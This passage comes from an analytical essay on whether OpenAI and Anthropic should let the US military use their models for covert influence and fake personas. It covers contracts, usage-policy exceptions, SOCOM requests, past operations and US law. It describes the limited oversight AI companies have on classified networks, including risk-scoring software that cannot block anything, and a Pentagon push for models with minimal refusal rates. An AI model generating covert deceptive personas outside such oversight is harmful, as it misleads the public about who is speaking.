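However, The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, had asked only for final contracts, and nothing on the document marked it as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation within hours, after the outlet contacted OpenAI, and later said the document was not the final version. The Pentagon promised the correct document but gave no date. The agreement of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but all of its text is blacked out.

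The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply one. The Pentagon could have had harmless reasons for such a request. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic's models for national security customers, called Claude Gov, "refuse less" when they handle classified material, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security*.

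Fewer refusals would still remove one obstacle to covert influence work. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, but a military model with "minimal refusal rates" might have helped with a similar request. The document does not specify which kinds of request the Pentagon had in mind.

### What a company can see on a classified network

OpenAI's threat reports depend on its records of what people ask ChatGPT. A company may have no such records when its model runs on a classified network. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the Pentagon and no "direct visibility" into how the Pentagon used Claude. Software in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an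 airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

OpenAI claims to have more control. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the red lines. The contract of 27 February contains a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked it out completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI.

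Even if OpenAI's software works as described, it may not catch covert influence. OpenAI said the software applies its three red lines and other principles it did not name. Software designed to detect surveillance or autonomous weapons would be unlikely to flag a request to write a newspaper column under an invented author's name.

### What OpenAI refuses to support

OpenAI set out its general position in *Principles for National Security Partnerships* (2026). The company expects to work with the United States and its allies, and argues that democracies should not lack powerful AI while authoritarian states use it. The document lists uses that OpenAI will not support. Covert influence abroad is not among them, though some of the clauses might still apply to it.

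| What OpenAI will not support | Whether the clause could cover covert influence abroad |
|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance, including retaliation for the lawful exercise of rights and fabricated evidence | No; it protects people within the government's own jurisdiction |
| High-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment | Hardly; it concerns decisions about an identifiable person's rights, liberty or safety |
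| Use of force without appropriate human judgment | No |
| War crimes, genocide and other gross violations of human rights | Yes, if a campaign helped to bring them about |
| Breaking the laws that govern public authority, or evading oversight | Yes, if a campaign was illegal or officials hid it from those who should supervise it |
| Circumventing elections | Perhaps, if a campaign targeted a foreign election |

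The clause on elections is the most promising, but it appears in a passage about keeping governments accountable to their own people. A government that secretly manipulated its own voters would clearly break it. The clause would protect voters in another country only if OpenAI read it more broadly.

The document's general aims might also count against a covert campaign. OpenAI wants governments to use its AI in ways that benefit people and strengthen democracy, and it is hard to see how deceiving the citizens of another democracy would do either. But the company also accepts that some protective uses involve hard trade-offs, which accountable governments acting under the rule of law should decide. It does not categorically exclude intelligence operations or offensive military operations. A Pentagon official could cite these passages to support a campaign against a hostile state.

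### How OpenAI can grant an exception

OpenAI can also grant an approved-use exception, which is written permission for a named customer to do something the public usage policy forbids. Under the November 2026 policy, the company may grant "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions" when a use benefits society and has appropriate safeguards. It considers the customer, the proposed use, the safeguards and the customer's commitments to comply. An exception covers only the customer, use and conditions that OpenAI has approved.

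Under OpenAI's policy, a military customer that wanted to deceive people would need both approval for national security work and an exception from the ban on manipulation and deception. OpenAI does not list which restrictions it is willing to waive. It names some that apply to every national security customer, on human judgment, mass domestic surveillance and the evasion of law or oversight, but the ban on deception is not among them.

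It is also unclear whether the usage policy or the February contract takes precedence. The published excerpts of the contract allow "all lawful purposes" and do not mention the policy. The Pentagon needs an exception before it can use ChatGPT to run fake personas if the policy applies, but may need only a legal basis if the contract takes precedence.

OpenAI compares its decisions to case law, in which each decision guides the next. It promises to share these precedents "with the company" but hasn't promised to publish them, so outsiders might never learn how it decided.

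### Anthropic's exceptions and its two red lines

Anthropic's first exceptions were narrower. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government*, from June 2024, let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, including "identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns". All other restrictions remained, including those on weapons, censorship, malicious cyber operations and disinformation campaigns, so the agencies still could not use Claude to run covert influence operations.

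Anthropic later relaxed some of these limits. In October 2025 it planned to let military customers conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). It also planned to let them generate "content for military purposes", but the examples were war games and training materials, which are not meant for the public. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

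In the dispute that followed, Anthropic publicly defended only its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Users of the forum LessWrong argued over what this implied in *Why is Anthropic is okay with being used for disinformation*. One user took "red line" to mean that Anthropic was willing to give up everything else, including its ban on disinformation. Another replied that a company can negotiate over a rule without being ready to abandon it, and pointed out that Anthropic's published exceptions still ruled out disinformation campaigns. The first user answered that the company had given those exceptions only as an example, so other contracts could differ.

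The court record makes the first reading more plausible than it was when they wrote. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions and had already relaxed its rule on cyber operations, which was on the same 2024 list as disinformation. But the court did not list the restrictions Anthropic offered to drop, and the talks failed, so the offer may never have taken effect. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has allowed a government to use Claude for covert influence.

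Anthropic's current policy lets it sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal authority, provided it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not name any rule that every such contract must keep, so the policy does not guarantee that a contract will keep the company's detailed ban on fake personas or its two red lines.

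## Whether a company should supply fake personas to the US military

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) oversees America's elite forces and coordinates the military's influence operations on the internet. Since 2022 it has repeatedly asked companies for tools to create convincing fake people or spread propaganda. The US military has already run fake personas abroad, so AI companies have some evidence of how the military might use more convincing ones.

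### What the military has asked for

In October 2022 SOCOM added a section on influence to its public wish list of future technology. It wanted "next generation" deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with machine learning). The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* drew attention to the request in March 2023. SOCOM listed "disinformation campaigns", a term governments usually use for what their enemies do, among the activities it hoped to improve.

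The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024) describes an October 2024 wish list in which special forces sought profiles of unique people who did not exist, with identity-card photos and "selfie video" that social media algorithms could not detect as fake. The only use mentioned was to "gather information from public online forums". Reading a forum rarely requires a selfie video, though some online services demand one as proof that a user is real. Such a video would be just as useful for winning an audience's trust.

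The next request was openly about persuasion. Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, reported that SOCOM wanted teams of AI agents to "increase the scale of influence operations". SOCOM complained that the internet moved too fast for its staff and hoped to "suppress dissenting arguments" abroad. Dan Lessard, a SOCOM spokesperson, said that humans would oversee all such tools and that the operations did not target Americans.

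Some fake personas for the military have no public audience. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones* that in September 2026 the Pentagon asked small businesses for AI "personalities" that would make decoy phones behave like real people's phones. The aim was to fool foreign surveillance software that looks for patterns in phone traffic.

All of these are requests and not purchases. They show what the military wants, but not whether anyone has supplied it.

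### What the military has done

In August 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, described well over 100 accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. The accounts promoted pro-Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia, and the researchers linked them to the Pentagon. DiResta (2026), in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, recalls that some spread wild rumours, such as that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. Almost nobody engaged with the accounts.

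A month later The Washington Post reported that Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's head of policy, had ordered a review of such operations. According to DiResta, who co-wrote the 2022 study, the worry was that fake personas could damage American credibility even when their claims were true.

In 2024 Reuters reported a more serious case, in which a SOCOM campaign had used fake social media users to undermine confidence in China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines, a US ally.

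More recent Pentagon-linked sites seem to depend on advertising instead of fake accounts. DiResta identified seven, which publish in languages from Arabic to Korean. General Dynamics Information Technology, a contractor that once ran websites for SOCOM, advertises all seven through Google, though this does not prove that the military controls what they publish. Posts from the sites' main X accounts got more than 67 million views. *Entorno Diario*, a site for Latin American readers, got over 56 million of them, but its views fell to almost nothing whenever the promotion appeared to stop.

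The network's sites fall somewhere between open messaging and a covert operation. *Entorno Diario* was mostly accurate. DiResta checked 42 of its articles and found one major factual error. But about 70% of the 553 articles DiResta recovered mentioned China, and none of those seemed to portray its role in the region favorably. Two of the other sites disclose US government funding but don't mention the military, and their social media profiles disclose neither. DiResta could not verify 31 of the network's 55 named authors, though some of those 31 may be real.

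There is no public evidence that the US military has used a leading AI company's model to run personas. Some of the accounts removed in 2022 had AI-generated faces, and one of the newer sites used an AI-generated newsreader on Instagram, but DiResta does not name the software. The threat reports since 2024 do not appear to name a US government operation. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the reports are selective and companies may see little of classified work.

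### What US law allows

In 2019, Congress affirmed that the defense secretary may conduct clandestine operations abroad in the "information environment" to defend the United States, its allies and its interests. The provision, now in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor* section, allows these operations even where there is no fighting and includes "influence" among their permitted purposes. Chesney (2019), in *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA*, called the authority "quite broad" because Congress did not specify how serious a threat to American interests had to be to justify an operation.

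Congress also classed these operations as traditional military activities. This exempts them from the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, which requires the president to approve covert actions in writing and normally to tell the intelligence committees before they start. Military campaigns face lighter checks, with the Pentagon briefing the armed services and appropriations committees every quarter. Chesney thought Congress probably should have required faster notice, and in December 2022 it did. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 398* now requires the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 48 hours after it puts a new plan into effect, and to describe the target audience, tactics and cost. The U.S. Code's *Notifications relating to military operations in the information environment* also requires it to tell the head of the US mission in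 the target country before it authorises an operation there.

The law protects Americans much more strongly. Section 398 forbids the military to spend money on clandestine campaigns "designed to influence" US politics, policies, media or the opinions of Americans. FindLaw's *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes* reproduces a broader ban, which covers any Pentagon propaganda within the United States unless another law specifically authorises it. Protect Democracy's *Propaganda Rider Two Pager* (2026) describes a similar ban in this year's spending law that extends to private contractors.

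| Campaign | Whether these laws rule it out |
|---|---|
| Fake Americans who try to sway a US election | Yes |
| Pentagon propaganda for readers in the United States | Yes, unless another law specifically authorises it |
| Fake locals who try to sway opinion in a foreign country in peacetime | No, if the campaign serves an authorised purpose and the Pentagon gives the required notices |
| A foreign campaign that Americans also happen to see | No, but the Pentagon must manage the risk |
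| False health claims for an ally's public | No; none of these laws requires the content to be true |

An AI company that agreed to "any lawful use" could object to fake personas aimed at Americans, such as a fake voter in Ohio, but would have much less ground to object to those aimed at people abroad, such as a fake nurse in Manila.

### The consistency argument

The main argument against supplying personas is that it would contradict the companies' own rules. It has two premises and a conclusion:

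1. The companies forbid fake personas and hidden sponsors because people cannot properly judge a message when they are misled about its source, and this harms public debate.
2. The harm is the same whichever state hides behind the message.
3. An exception for the United States therefore contradicts the reason for the rules.

A company could answer that it wrote its rules to protect democracies from authoritarian states, so helping a democracy does not contradict them. OpenAI's principles for national security work tend to support this view, but OpenAI has also acted against the Israeli firm Stoic and the Rudnev network, and neither case depended on a link to an authoritarian state. The operators in both cases hid who they were, as the Russian and Chinese operators did, so the concern about hidden sources explains OpenAI's enforcement better.

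The claim that all states do the same harm is more disputed. One objection is that the United States has democratic oversight and its rivals do not, since Congress hears about American campaigns and can cut off their funding. But this oversight mainly serves Americans. A parent in Manila who reads an anonymous warning about a vaccine cannot vote in US elections or see the confidential notice sent to a committee in Washington. The committees may also hear of a plan only after it has begun. The fake accounts of 2022 and the vaccine campaign predate the 48-hour rule, so they are not evidence of how well it works. Kahl's review followed the researchers' report, however, which shows that outsiders can matter more than official supervisors.

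Oversight has limits at home too. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon covertly fills US gov't roles with conservative military influencers* summarises an August 2026 Washington Post investigation that relied on anonymous sources and Pentagon records. According to the investigation, the Pentagon quietly gave government posts to retired officers with large online followings who defended Hegseth and the administration. The officers are real people, not fake personas, and the report does not establish that anyone broke the law. Still, their readers did not know that some of them worked for the Pentagon.

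Another objection is that rivals already use fake personas, so a country that refuses to use them is at a disadvantage. The threat is real, and Congress mentioned foreign influence campaigns when it affirmed the military's powers. But a government can expose a foreign operation without copying it. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told The Intercept that the Pentagon "should not be fighting fire with fire" because deepfakes cast doubt on all information. When Russian operators released a fake recording about water supplies in La Paz, the Bolivian government denied it under its own name. A second set of fake Bolivian personas, run from the United States, would only have made it harder for people there to know whom to believe.

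American diplomats can also answer propaganda openly. In March 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told them to counter anti-American propaganda on X and to work with military psychological operations units, according to *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’* (Satter, 2026). Klonick (2026) wrote that such an instruction would have been unthinkable until recently. Embassy posts can be honest, but working with those units gives foreign readers a reason to distrust the embassy too.

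The best objection is that some deception is too narrowly targeted to do much harm to public debate. A persona that deceives a handful of terrorist recruiters does little, because their conversations are not part of that debate, and a decoy phone does none. John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer, drew a similar line in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He accepted deepfakes in armed conflict, where they might protect advancing troops, but rejected them in peacetime competition because "credibility is currency" and the added confusion would outweigh any benefit.

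This objection limits the consistency argument but does not defeat it. A company can make an exception for narrow deception, but not for campaigns aimed at the public, without contradicting the reason for its rules. Even a narrow exception has to depend on the target and the safeguards, not the customer's nationality. A company that would grant the exception to the United States but refuse it to another accountable democracy on the same terms would still be inconsistent.

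### Who should decide

Supporters of supplying fake personas can also argue that the decision belongs to the elected president and Congress, and that a company that refuses puts its own foreign policy in place of the country's. Congress has authorised clandestine influence abroad. The executives of OpenAI and Anthropic are unelected and see far less intelligence about foreign threats than officials do.

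The reply is that a supplier may decline a sale. Congress authorised the Pentagon to conduct these operations, but the statute does not oblige any company to equip them. Refusing to supply the military does not give a company control over it. The Pentagon can buy elsewhere, as the district court noted in the Anthropic case. The government would have a stronger claim if it lawfully compelled a company to supply, but then the company would no longer be making the choice.

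The reply would be weaker if a few companies controlled the only usable models and all refused, since together they could block a policy that Congress had approved. Today they could not, because anyone can download a capable model. The appeal to democracy also has a weakness, because a covert campaign succeeds only if voters do not hear of it. They therefore cannot punish the government for it as they could for a war or a tax. A few committee members can object on their behalf, but this gives the campaign a weaker mandate than an open policy has.

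### The likely costs and benefits

Exposure is the most obvious practical risk. Researchers and reporters uncovered US operations in 2022 and 2024, and both involved ordinary social media accounts that outsiders could examine. Other operations may have stayed secret, so it is impossible to tell from these cases how often operations are exposed. No one in this debate has measured how much trust the United States lost, either. Daniel Byman of Georgetown University, who advised the State Department, told The Intercept there was "a legitimate concern that the U.S. will be seen as hypocritical". He also feared that Americans would become more suspicious of what their own government tells them.

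Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned that American use of fake personas would encourage other militaries to use them too. This is plausible for countries that have not started, but less convincing for Russia, China and Iran, which already run such operations and would probably continue whatever the Pentagon did.

Campaigns aimed at foreigners can spill over to American readers because the internet has no reliable borders, and the legal ban covers campaigns "designed to influence" Americans, not those that reach them by accident. *Entorno Diario*'s English account got only 2,426 views from 135 posts, so it can hardly have changed many American minds, but a persona that argued in English about a war or a vaccine could reach many more people. AI agents that reply "in real time", as SOCOM wanted, would make spill-over harder to control, because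 they might answer an American before any human noticed.

Supplying personas could also make the companies' threat reports less credible. Readers already have to take OpenAI's attributions partly on trust. If OpenAI secretly supplied personas to the US military, its investigators might find a customer's campaign and have to keep quiet about it. Outsiders could still check clues such as copied articles, but they couldn't check whether the company had looked equally hard at everyone. In December 2022 The Intercept reported that SOCOM had persuaded Twitter to permit a network of sham accounts, against the company's own policies. Twitter was removing other states' fake accounts as well, so the exception made its enforcement look selective.

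Supporters can point out that AI lets a small unit write fluently in many languages. Biddle also cites a 2024 study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* which found that AI-written text persuaded Americans nearly as well as real foreign propaganda. Persuasion in a study may not lead to success in the field, however. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), DiResta wrote that AI could improve both the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remained in doubt. The Pentagon's experience suggests that lack of an audience was a bigger problem for its fake accounts than poor writing, and it has since gained an audience by buying advertising.

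Refusal probably would not stop a determined contractor. SOCOM's 2024 wish list mentioned software like StyleGAN, which Nvidia released in 2019 and anyone could use to make faces of people who did not exist. Open-weight language models can already write short comments without a developer monitoring their use. Refusal would matter more for the agent teams SOCOM requested in 2025, which need stronger models and more engineering, but even there it would probably only delay the work or make it more expensive. The better reason to refuse is that the company avoids taking part and can still enforce its rules on everyone else.

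### Two personas compared

Suppose special forces want to invent a 19-year-old sympathiser who joins a private chat room where a terrorist group recruits. They would use the persona to gather names and try to talk newcomers out of joining the group. US law can permit both tasks, because the covert-action rules exclude work whose main purpose is gathering intelligence, and the military may conduct influence operations abroad if it notifies Congress. Anthropic's published usage policy forbids the persona, and OpenAI would have to approve the intelligence work and waive its ban on deception.

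A company could defend such a waiver because the persona deceives people who have entered a chat room run by a violent group, not the wider public. Tramazzo thought deepfakes might hinder terrorist recruitment, but he accepted them in armed conflict, which would not cover a chat room far from any war. The company should still worry that some members may be journalists, curious teenagers or Americans, and that a persona that tries too hard to seem genuine could encourage an attack. Sensible conditions would limit the permission to a named group and a fixed period, ban any use of a real person's face, keep the persona off public pages and require a human to approve each message. The company would also need a way to check that these conditions were met, but on a classified network it might have only the Pentagon's word that the persona had never left the chat room.

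Now suppose the same unit also wants a fake nurse in an allied country who tells her neighbours on Facebook that a Chinese vaccine is dangerous. The Pentagon could probably find legal authority for this if it described the campaign as a defence of American interests against China, told the US ambassador beforehand and notified Congress within 48 hours. But the nurse's audience is the general public, and some of her readers may refuse a vaccine that would have protected them. They cannot discount her advice as a foreign military's view because they do not know who is behind it. A company that bans a Russian operator for inventing such a nurse has no consistent reason to supply one to an American operator.

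A company should still refuse to supply the fake nurse if her warning is accurate. The embassy could publish the evidence under its own name, and local doctors could check it. The military would need the nurse only if it expected people to trust the warning less once they knew its source, which they are entitled to know. To keep the right to refuse, a company would need to exclude public-facing personas before it signs an "any lawful use" contract.
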